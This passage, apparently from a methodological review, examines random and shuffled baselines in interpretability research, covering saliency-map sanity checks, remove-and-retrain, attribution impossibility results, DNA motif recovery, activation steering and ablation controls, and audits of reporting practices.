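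Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the trained network has to ignore something prominent. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked clearly different from those for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps rather than scores over many images, but the examples are enough to show that Guided Backprop can depend on what a network has learned.

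Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test favors noisy maps when it measures change with SSIM, the usual measure of similarity. SSIM includes the covariance between the two maps, which is about zero when both are pure noise, so a method that ignores the network and draws random numbers gets a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy in deep networks, so they have an unfair advantage.

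The order of randomisation also matters. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still filter out the same information as before, and the regions with the strongest activations will probably still dominate the output. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the originals. A faithful attribution map should then stay partly the same, and a method whose map changes completely may just be noisier.

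The choice of test can reverse the ranking of attribution methods. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 images and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backprop did substantially better on this test than gradients and integrated gradients, although it does worse on the randomisation test, which randomises the network's weights. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, and not to rank the methods that pass.

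*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to these checks. One averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Gradient methods then scored worse, as expected if noise had been helping them. The largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

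The other repair drops similarity altogether. It sorts the scores in a map into bins and computes their entropy ξ, then reports

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained,

where ξ_random comes from the same network with all its weights randomised. A method that always outputs noise would score about zero, because its entropy would be the same for both networks. The measure assumes that a random network should have a more complex map than a trained one. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods was consistently the best.

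### Deleting the top inputs and retraining

An attribution map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. One way to check is to replace the highest-scoring pixels with grey and see whether the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy might fall whichever pixels are replaced, because the altered images are unlike the training images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this problem. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly identified 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained most of the information needed, and accuracy fell mostly because the damaged images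 looked unfamiliar to the original network.

Their solution, remove-and-retrain, works as follows:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its test accuracy. Repeat with five random starting points.
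4. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels. A good method should lower accuracy more than the random choice does.

Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show why step 3 is necessary. Each example had 16 features, only four of which were informative. They deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had deleted all 12 useless features.

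They then applied the method to three photograph collections, deleting between 10% and 90% of the pixels. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than random deletion in every setting, and no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, didn't help. But two similar methods beat random deletion by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance across the noisy copies. Squaring the scores of a single map gave only a slight advantage over random deletion.

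A method can do worse than random without finding the least important pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can infer scattered missing pixels from their surroundings, but not a whole missing object. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels that were more spread out.

Later work suggests that smoothness by itself improves the score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran remove-and-retrain on a set of small images. Removing pixels according to integrated gradients, Guided Backprop or DeepSHAP did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Another method, InputIBA, did much better, and smoothing its maps raised it to the level of the two best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023)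 also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A fairer random baseline would delete random patches about as large and as smooth as the regions the method selects.

Retraining has another drawback, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The new network is not the one that produced the scores, and it may learn to use information that the original network did not use. If two features contain the same information, deleting one may have no effect after retraining, even if the original network depended on it.

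### Deletion without retraining

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so many researchers still delete inputs without retraining the model. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods this way on over 2,000 images. They found that the methods ranked very differently depending on whether the deleted pixels were replaced with zeros, noise, averages or shuffled pixels.

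The same thing happens with a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. Setting x_i to zero removes w_i x_i from the output, so the best deletion order depends on the gradient multiplied by the input. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by w_i/2 on average, so the best order depends on the gradient alone. Both are reasonable ways to delete an input, but they favour different methods.

A random map can also do well on a deletion test. In Zimmermann and Loho (2026), *Hidden Monotonicity*, a random map scored 3.57 on one such test, where lower is better. It beat integrated gradients (4.84) and occlusion (5.21), but lost to Guided Backprop (3.28) and LayerCAM (2.79), a relative of GradCAM. The random map came last on both tests of whether the scores fell on the object in the picture. Random deletion damages the whole image at once, which may be why the network's output falls so fast. Losing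 to a random map on a deletion test is therefore weak evidence against a method, and beating one may partly reflect how the method spreads its deletions.

### When scores can do no better than guessing

People often use attribution scores to predict what a model would do if an input changed. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can't reliably answer such questions. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

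- **Complete.** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs.
- **Linear.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the model comes from a rich class of functions. For any behaviour near the user's input, this class must include models that combine it with simple, piecewise linear behaviour everywhere else. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.

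Now take any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, such as an output that rises with the credit score and one that falls. For any rule that chooses between them using only the attribution scores,

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity,

where both rates refer to the worst case over all models in the class. The guaranteed rate of correct detections is no higher than the worst rate of false alarms. A coin toss does just as well.

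For a model with one input, completeness fixes the attribution score at f(x) − f(reference), which doesn't determine how the output responds to a small change in x. Suppose one model computes f(x) = x, and another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls in a straight line, passing through 1 at x = 1. At x = 1, with a reference of 0, both have a score of 1, but a small increase in x raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any score can occur with any local behaviour, because adjusting the model far from x can always produce the required total.

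The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that the scores are useless for every trained network. It differs from Sarpong and Commey's description of it as a proof that no attribution method can have all of a small set of desirable properties at once. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem goes beyond the worst case. For simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, and under a condition on the reference inputs, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to predict how changing one input would affect the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods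 sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

They recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and rerunning the model, many times over. Their theorem also means that a score near zero doesn't imply no effect, although it is commonly read that way. They cite researchers who concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule for a clinical trial had no effect on the survival results.

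### Finding known patterns in DNA

For some tasks, we already know which parts of the input matter. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA at short patterns called motifs, and biologists know many of these motifs. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, trained DNA language models to recognise 512-letter sequences that contain a binding site. They scored each letter with integrated gradients, found the motif-length window with the highest total score, and measured how much of the motif it covered.

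A random window also covers part of the motif now and then. If the motif has L letters and the sequence has N, a window can start in N − L + 1 places. Unless the motif is near the end of the sequence, the overlaps for all these places add up to L² letters. The average share of the motif covered by chance is therefore

π = L / (N − L + 1).

Across 268 transcription factors, motifs ranged from 6 to 21 letters, so chance recovery varied 3.6-fold, from 0.0118 to 0.0427, regardless of the model. Motifs also tend to lie near the middle of the sequence, so for the factor CTCF, a guess based only on their usual position would recover 0.070, compared with 0.039 for a randomly placed window.

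Han and Kim correct a recovery rate s for chance with the formula (s − π) / (1 − π), where π is the recovery rate expected by chance. The corrected score is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect recovery. The table shows corrected scores for five factors from an earlier study, using the chance level based on position as π.

| Factor | Earlier study's verdict | Recovery | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
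| CTCF | Success | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | Partial failure | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| MAX | Success | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | Complete failure | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | Complete failure | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

Han and Kim conclude that the correction overturns the earlier classification, because GATA1 now ranks above one of the successes. But GATA1 already ranked second before the correction, so the correction doesn't explain its rank in this table. Han and Kim also give conflicting accounts of whether these figures come from their own models or from the earlier study's plots. GATA1's corrected score ranged from 0.271 to 0.491 over five training runs, and MAX's ranged from 0.276 to 0.326 over three, so the order of the two is uncertain. The gap between the three factors with good recovery and the two at chance is much larger than this variation.

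The comparison between factors also depends on how recovery rates are corrected for chance. In the earlier study's figures, recovery for CTCF was about twice that for MAX or GATA1. Han and Kim divided these rates by the chance level for a window placed anywhere, which put all three factors at 13 to 15 times chance. Their formula in the table would preserve most of CTCF's lead, with scores of about 0.57 for CTCF and 0.29 and 0.28 for MAX and GATA1.

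The attribution method may have failed on TBP and SP1 because the models hardly use these factors' motifs, in which case a faithful method shouldn't highlight them. A classifier that only counted short letter sequences did almost as well as the full model on these two factors. The models also gave completely random DNA higher scores than real binding sites, 0.983 against 0.745 for TBP and 0.946 against 0.917 for SP1.

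Han and Kim also masked letters in order of their scores and compared the result with masking in random order. For TBP and SP1, masking the top-scoring letters lowered the model's output more than random masking did, by 1.19 and 1.02 standard deviations. The top-scoring letters therefore affected the output, even though they were not in the motif. The difference was 1.39 standard deviations for GATA1 and 2.32 for MAX.

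For CTCF, the factor with the best recovery, it was −0.13, so the scores did no better than a random choice. But this test was unsuitable for CTCF, because the model still gave a fully masked sequence a 0.596 probability of containing a binding site. Masking a quarter of the letters raised the average output from 0.676 to 0.767. Running the model once on a fully masked input would reveal this problem before anyone compares attribution methods.

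## Steering and ablation compared with random directions

Researchers can change a model's activations as well as its inputs. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + c·v,

where h is the activation vector at one layer, v is a direction and c is the strength. Ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along a direction w of length 1:

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

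A probe may read a signal that the model never uses. If changing the activations along the signal's direction changes the model's behaviour, that is stronger evidence that the model uses the signal. But almost any large change to the activations affects behaviour, so the effect is evidence about that direction only if a change of equal size in a random direction has less effect.

Neurons linked to an error can be better than random neurons for steering a model, even when they are little better for detecting the error. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) selected neurons linked to errors such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. Probes on these neurons detected the errors with AUROCs at most 0.011 higher than probes on random neurons. When Qwen3-4B had no tools, it tried to call one on 53.4% of prompts. A steering direction built from the selected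 neurons cut this to 11.4%, while one built from random neurons in the same layers raised it to 58.0%. Steering only the neurons with the largest weights in the probe did no better than the controls (p = 0.238).

### Random vectors have effects too

The random direction had more effect in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. The real direction lowered false tool calls from 42.0% to 2.3%, but the random one also lowered them, to 23.9%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on which neurons Ke and colleagues selected.

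In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that random steering had an effect in the opposite direction. They trained a probe on OLMo 3.1 32B, an open language model, to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. They then steered the model along the probe's direction while it wrote 100 stories per condition. Without steering, about 40% of events changed a relationship.

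| Change in social events, percentage points | Second-highest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards social events | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Steering away from them | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random direction of equal length | −6.6 | −7.8 |

The probe's direction had a much larger effect than the random one, both when steering toward it and when steering away. But part of the drop from steering away may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Subtracting the random direction's drop of 7 or 8 points leaves 17.8 and 24.9 points. Jung and colleagues used only one random vector, so we don't know whether its effect is typical.

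Their pilot with Gemma 4 31B shows that two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts, so matching length is a weak standard for a random baseline. A probe could predict upcoming social events about as well as in OLMo, but steering failed. At one strength, both directions reduced social events, but an AI annotator judged 22 of 30 stories incoherent with one direction and 29 of 30 with the other. It judged none incoherent with a random vector of the same length.

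### Building a stronger baseline

A common way to find a steering direction is contrastive activation addition (CAA). The researcher collects n pairs of texts, one with the desired behaviour and one without, and computes the difference d_i between the activations for each pair. The steering vector is the average difference, rescaled to length 1. Researchers can compare it with increasingly demanding baselines:

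- **Random direction.** Draw every coordinate of z from a normal distribution and use v = z/‖z‖. This vector is almost perpendicular to the real one.
- **Random direction in the main subspace.** Put the k directions along which activations vary most into the columns of U, and mix them with random weights a, so that v = Ua/‖Ua‖. This avoids directions that the activations hardly use.
- **Shuffled signs.** Toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to reverse it, and average again: v = (1/n) Σ ε_i d_i, where each ε_i is +1 or −1. This keeps the texts and the method but breaks their consistent link to the behaviour, like a label shuffle within pairs.
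- **Equal disruption.** Adjust the strength of each random vector until it changes the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, combined the last of these with the other three. They measured disruption as

κ = E[KL(p(·|x) ‖ p_cv(·|x))],

averaged over neutral prompts x. Here p and p_cv are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when they are identical. They chose c separately for each vector so that κ was always between 0.09 and 0.11.

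For small changes, κ ≈ ½c²·vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to a shift in each direction. If s is a score for the behaviour and ∇s is its gradient, steering changes s by about c(v·∇s). Solving the first equation for c gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

With κ fixed, a vector can't gain an advantage just by disrupting the model more. It has to line up with the behaviour.

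Luo and colleagues tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. On 128 questions with two possible answers, it raised the intended answer's score relative to the other answer's by an average of 4.23. They compared this effect with those of 320 comparison vectors of each kind, using a significance threshold of 0.01.

| Baseline at equal disruption | Effect exceeded by 5% of vectors | Vectors that beat the real one | Corrected p-value | Vectors with cosine similarity to the real one of at least 0.5 |
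|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The real direction passed the first two tests and narrowly failed the third. The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real direction's effect. If the formula above held exactly, the effects of every random vector and its opposite would cancel out, and the average would be about zero. Disturbing this model in almost any direction therefore seems to have made it somewhat less likely to give the sycophantic answer.

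The average also obscures seven of the 128 questions, on which steering moved the score at least 1.5 in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues had required the worst cases to beat the baselines too, and those cases did not. The requirement can be met, since directions that made Qwen and a DeepSeek model continue English text in French passed all the tests. However, small departures from the test's assumptions about random signs would turn those passes into failures.

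### Why shuffled signs keep part of the direction

If every pair had the same difference d, shuffling the signs would give the vector (d/n) Σ ε_i. This vector is usually short because most of the signs cancel out, but it still lies along d, so rescaling it to full length restores either the real direction or its opposite.

Real pairs differ from one another but still share a component. Let u be the real direction and rms the root mean square over pairs. After shuffling, the part of the vector that lies along u has a standard deviation of rms(d_i·u)/√n, while the whole vector has a length of about rms(‖d_i‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other removes √n, so the cosine similarity with the real direction has a standard deviation of about

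A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(‖d_i‖).

Collecting more pairs therefore doesn't solve the problem. For the sycophancy direction, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions. The standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 across 21 combinations of texts, model and layer, with all the models coming from two related Qwen series.

The four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had cosine similarities with it of 0.80 to 0.93, so they were largely the same direction. The p-value is still valid, because reversing a pair should make no difference if the labels mean nothing. But a direction that fails this test may still be specific to the behaviour, because the shuffled vectors include near copies of it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the cosine similarities alongside the p-value, which requires no further runs of the model.

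Beating random directions is also limited evidence that the researcher has found exactly the right direction. Vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.30 to the real direction produced 73% of its effect, and those at 0.49 produced 85%. Many other directions would therefore have easily beaten the random baseline.

### Larger comparisons

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested CAA on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj steered towards and away from each behaviour, using the strength that had the largest effect while keeping accuracy loss on three general tests within a limit. This produced 109 settings. On new questions, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124. The average effects of random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels and vectors that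 caused equal disruption were close to zero.

The shuffled vectors' average effect could be close to zero even if many of them have large effects. A shuffled vector that keeps part of the real direction is as likely to point against it as along it, so these effects cancel out in the average. Because Raj steered in both directions, a general disturbance that always raised a score would also count as a gain in some settings and a loss in others, which pulls the average towards zero.

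The spread of the random results is more informative. The gain from the real direction exceeded the 97.5th percentile of gains from equal-length vectors in 105 of the 109 settings, from equal-disruption vectors in 92, and from shuffled vectors in only 79. The shuffled vectors were harder to beat than the equal-disruption vectors, as one would expect from the analysis by Luo and colleagues, although Raj describes equal disruption as the stricter control. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real direction beat the shuffled vectors in only 17 of 32 settings.

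Each comparison used only 20 random vectors, so the 97.5th percentile lies between the two highest random results, and Raj treats these counts as descriptive. The learned directions' consistent advantage across models and behaviours is good evidence that they matter overall, but not that any particular one does.

Random baselines are easier to beat when the intended effect is very specific. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) grouped Gemma 2 2B's internal features, which resemble SAE latents, by concept. The model normally completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. They suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for another, and counted how often the model named the other state's capital.

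| Successful swaps | Labelled features | Random features | Features with equal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random features matched the labelled ones in number and layer. The last column is a better test because its features had an estimated influence on the output comparable to that of the labelled ones. The labelled features did much better on the first three tasks and had a smaller advantage on painters. But a random change is unlikely to make a model name one particular city, and some of the labelled features directly promote the answer word. The result shows that the labels identify features with the expected effect, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses those features to reason.

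### Steering the answer letter

A direction can beat every random vector and still control something other than the intended concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. When they built the steering directions, the letter A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a direction that seems to promote "expected" might just promote the letter C.

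They kept each direction fixed but changed which letter stood for which category. They then measured how far steering moved the model towards the intended category and how far towards that category's old letter. They subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length from every figure.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Effect on the intended category | Effect on its old letter |
|---|---|---|
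| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 2.18 | 4.13 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 0.02 | 3.19 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | −0.97 | 3.07 |

Swapping the letters for "taboo" and "expected" cut the direction's effect on the intended category from 4.63 to 0.02, but the direction still pushed the model towards the old letters. Comparison with a random vector can't reveal this problem. A random vector has no particular link to either the category or the letter, so the real direction beats it whichever of the two the real direction promotes.

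Further tests supported the same explanation. When Gao and colleagues built the directions from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, the pull towards the old letters almost disappeared. A component containing 15.4% of the original directions' squared length accounted for 96.3% of that pull.

The figures in the table average four models and three pairs of categories, so 0.02 may combine effects in opposite directions. In a broader test that also varied the answer symbols and the order of the options, steering followed the meaning more than the symbols in Qwen2.5-7B, but the opposite was true in the other three models. On a different dataset of moral judgements, steering followed the meaning more than the letters under all five new assignments. Researchers can tell whether steering follows the letter or the meaning only by changing the labels.

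The sycophancy direction that Luo and colleagues tested has a similar weakness. In the pairs they used to build it, the desired answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". They later tested directions on facts that a user stated either correctly or incorrectly. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score for the truth when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests that steering makes the models more likely to contradict people in general.

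Steering that works on multiple-choice questions may also fail in ordinary writing. Raj had a language model rate free-form answers for hallucination on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering against hallucination didn't reduce it. Sycophancy did change as intended, from 1.35 with steering against it to 2.77 with steering towards it.

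### Ablating one direction

*Refit the Probe* shows that information usually survives the ablation of a probe's direction. A fall in performance after ablation therefore doesn't prove that the model needs the information, nor does unchanged performance prove that it doesn't, though researchers often draw both conclusions.

Suppose the activations contain the same fact y twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second. The activations still contain y in both cases, so the experiment hasn't tested whether the model can perform the task without y.

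New probes also recovered the information after ablation in the small puzzle-solving networks. On the bracket task, ablating the probe's direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations was still 100% accurate. Another network, which used a recurrent design called Mamba, classified whether its input contained an odd or even number of ones. A new probe was 98.8% accurate after the ablation, compared with 98.7% before it.

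A random baseline doesn't solve this problem. Intervening on random directions with about the same variance as the probe's direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%. The damage on the bracket task was therefore specific to the probe's direction, even though the information was still there.

A better test is to ablate the direction, train a new probe, ablate that probe's direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. The experimenters then removed all these directions from the running network and checked whether this did more damage than removing the same number of random directions.

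| Task and network | Directions removed | Above-chance accuracy lost, probe directions | Above-chance accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |
| Odd or even, Mamba-2 | 66 on average | 97% | 0% |
| Odd or even, Mamba | 72 on average | 46% | 0% |
| Odd or even, Pythia-160M | 256 | 71% | 2% |

On the odd-or-even task and a similar one about reordering three objects, ablating a single direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9%, which made the information look unimportant. Removing the larger sets lowered it by 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and small network. The random comparison is necessary because the layer has only 128 dimensions, so removing any 100 of them does a lot of damage, as the second row shows.

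Using as many random directions as probe directions is an incomplete control, because probe directions usually carry much more of the activations' variance. Random sets with equal variance would be a stricter baseline. In most of the larger pretrained models, including Pythia-160M, a probe could still beat chance at the experimenters' limit of 256 directions.

Even complete removal eliminates only the information that a linear probe can read. In one run of the Mamba network, after 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 51.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but the network solved the task as well as before. It may still have held the information in a form that a linear probe could not detect.

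## How often the comparison is reported

No one appears to have published a count of papers that compare an internal signal with shuffled labels, a random direction or an untrained network. The nearest equivalent is Kriegeskorte and colleagues' count of brain-imaging papers with circular analysis. Audits of AI interpretability have counted other practices, such as user studies and stated assumptions, but the rates of these practices are little help in estimating how often papers include a baseline.

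### Audits of related practices

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 papers on explaining AI models from three major machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. *Position*, which reports the analysis, argues for more foundational research on the subject. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness (whether an explanation matches what the model does), and 11% included a user study.

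The true rate for baselines could be lower than 56%, because researchers can test faithfulness by deleting the top-scoring inputs without deleting random ones for comparison. It could also be higher, because they can compare a probe with shuffled labels without calling it a test of faithfulness. The coding is uncertain too. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of Gemini's answers by hand, about one per question, and agreed with 22 (88%). The true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%.

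Counts of user studies show how much a rate can depend on the search method. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts in the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation". Three people scored each of the 253, and 128 (0.7% of the 18,254) included a test of the paper's method with people.

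However, Suh and colleagues didn't read the other 18,001 papers, so they missed any user study that the abstract left out or described in different words. The 11% rate at the machine-learning conferences is about 16 times theirs, and they cite a review of 300 papers in which one in five had evaluated a method with users. The samples differ, so the rates need not agree. But a keyword search would probably work even less well for baselines, which researchers often describe only in the methods section or an appendix.

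In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for identification assumptions in ten papers, which they picked deliberately to cover several methods. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from an experiment. For example, researchers who copy activations from one run of a model into another assume that this doesn't switch on a pathway the model doesn't normally use. One person coded the papers. None had a section listing its assumptions. Five treated a validation score, such as the effect of an ablation, as enough to support a causal claim, and three partly did so. The other two, both mainly critiques of existing methods, kept the score and the assumptions separate.

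Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers using only their abstracts and publication details. They report that none of the 30 has a section on identification assumptions, although an abstract can't show which sections a paper contains. They count 19 to 26 papers that rely on a validation score instead of stating assumptions, depending on how they resolve disagreements between the coders. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when coders always agree, was 0.43 for this question and 0.26 for whether a paper discloses its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers don't state assumptions clearly. It could also mean that the coding rules are unclear or that abstracts contain too little information.

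These codes don't show whether a paper had a baseline. One of the ten papers, the original study of distributed alignment search, tested the method on random networks. Lin and Liu rated that study "partial" on whether it tested its assumptions, the same rating they gave two other papers.

### What readers can't see or check

Noël surveyed five papers that measure the importance of a single SAE latent by removing it. Noël checked whether each paper stated the token at which it measured the effect, and whether it divided the effect by the size of the change to the activations. Noël found that none reported this division, though one used a different kind of measure. Noël also concludes that none states the token, but the survey's table lists "one curated token" for one of them.

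Noël's experiments showed that the choice of token can make two SAEs appear to disagree. Dividing an effect by the size of the change in activations can also reverse a comparison with a random baseline. Noël compared the most rarely active latents of a trained SAE with similarly rare latents of a random one. Removing a trained latent typically had 0.68 times the effect of removing a random one, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of change in the activations, and both 95% intervals excluded 1. A paper can therefore report a random baseline but omit a detail that determines whether the trained SAE beats it.

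A survey of papers can show only what researchers reported. Noël expects that some used these controls without describing them. Noël's earlier draft did not mention how the token was chosen, because the usual method "did not look like a choice".

Searching a project's code could reveal baselines that researchers ran but never reported. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that runs a project's code as well as reading its report. It found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of the 30 interpretability projects they tested. But AI agents had produced 20 of those projects, and an item counted as failed if the evaluator failed it in any of three runs. The figure is therefore weak evidence about papers by human researchers, and it doesn't measure how often projects include baselines.

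If researchers release their data, readers can run a missing baseline themselves. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, looked for released data in papers on routing questions between language models, for example by sending hard ones to a stronger model. They randomly sampled 40 of the 125 papers that had passed abstract screening, read them all and kept 38 as relevant. They found no released model outputs for any of the 38, so the true share of such papers that release them is probably below about 9%. Seventeen papers described their labelling rule well enough for others to reproduce it, and only three checked whether the label measured what it was supposed to.

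The outputs matter because a score can agree with a proxy label just by being derived from the same words. Weon and Kang showed this with a score based on the first 50 characters of models' answers to HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The score had an AUROC of 0.697 against a proxy label based on the same 50 characters, but only about 0.51 against correctness.

This problem can't affect 19 of the 38 papers, because their scores use only the question. Another 13 use generated text, and six don't specify the input. A shuffled baseline also needs less data than Weon and Kang's test, since it requires only the score and label for each case. Weon and Kang did not count how many papers release these scores and labels.

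### The genomics case

Researchers can recommend a baseline and still leave it out of their own work. In *Position*, a paper on interpretability in genomics, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a Gemini model to code 3,575 papers from a keyword search. According to this coding, 86% of the papers used only one interpretability method, nearly half relied on visual inspection, and most showed just one to three successful examples. One of the researchers checked 100 of the papers, and overall agreement with the model's coding was 98%.

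The coding form covered the methods, the reasons for choosing them, the types of validation, and the successes and failures. It had no question about random baselines, even though the paper's guidelines require them. The second guideline is to compare importance scores with randomly assigned ones, and to consider a control with shuffled DNA letters. The fifth, for studies with more computing power, is to compare masking the top-scoring letters with masking random ones.

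Zhou and colleagues also tested five attribution methods on the five transcription factors that Han and Kim later re-examined. Zhou and colleagues followed several of their other guidelines by using different kinds of methods, numerical measures and whole-dataset results, but their main text does not include the random baselines.

| Test | Baseline in the guidelines | Comparison in the main text |
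|---|---|---|
| Do the methods agree with one another? | Random importance scores | Pairs of methods |
| Does masking the top-scoring letters change the prediction? | Random masking | Methods and transcription factors |
| Do the top-scoring letters overlap the known motif? | Random importance scores, possibly also shuffled DNA | Methods and transcription factors |

Han and Kim pointed out that the baseline was missing for motif overlap. Adding it would not have changed Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the methods failed to find the SP1 and TBP motifs, for which the overlap was no better than chance.

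The baseline matters more for the result on agreement. Zhou and colleagues compared the 20 highest-scoring positions from each pair of methods using Jaccard similarity, the number of positions both methods chose divided by the number either chose. The highest average for any pair was 0.494, which they describe as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. Han and Kim calculate that random choices would give 0.020. At 0.494, two sets of 20 share about 13 positions, while random sets would share fewer than one on average. The two closest methods therefore agreed far more than they would by chance, but still differed on about a third of their choices.

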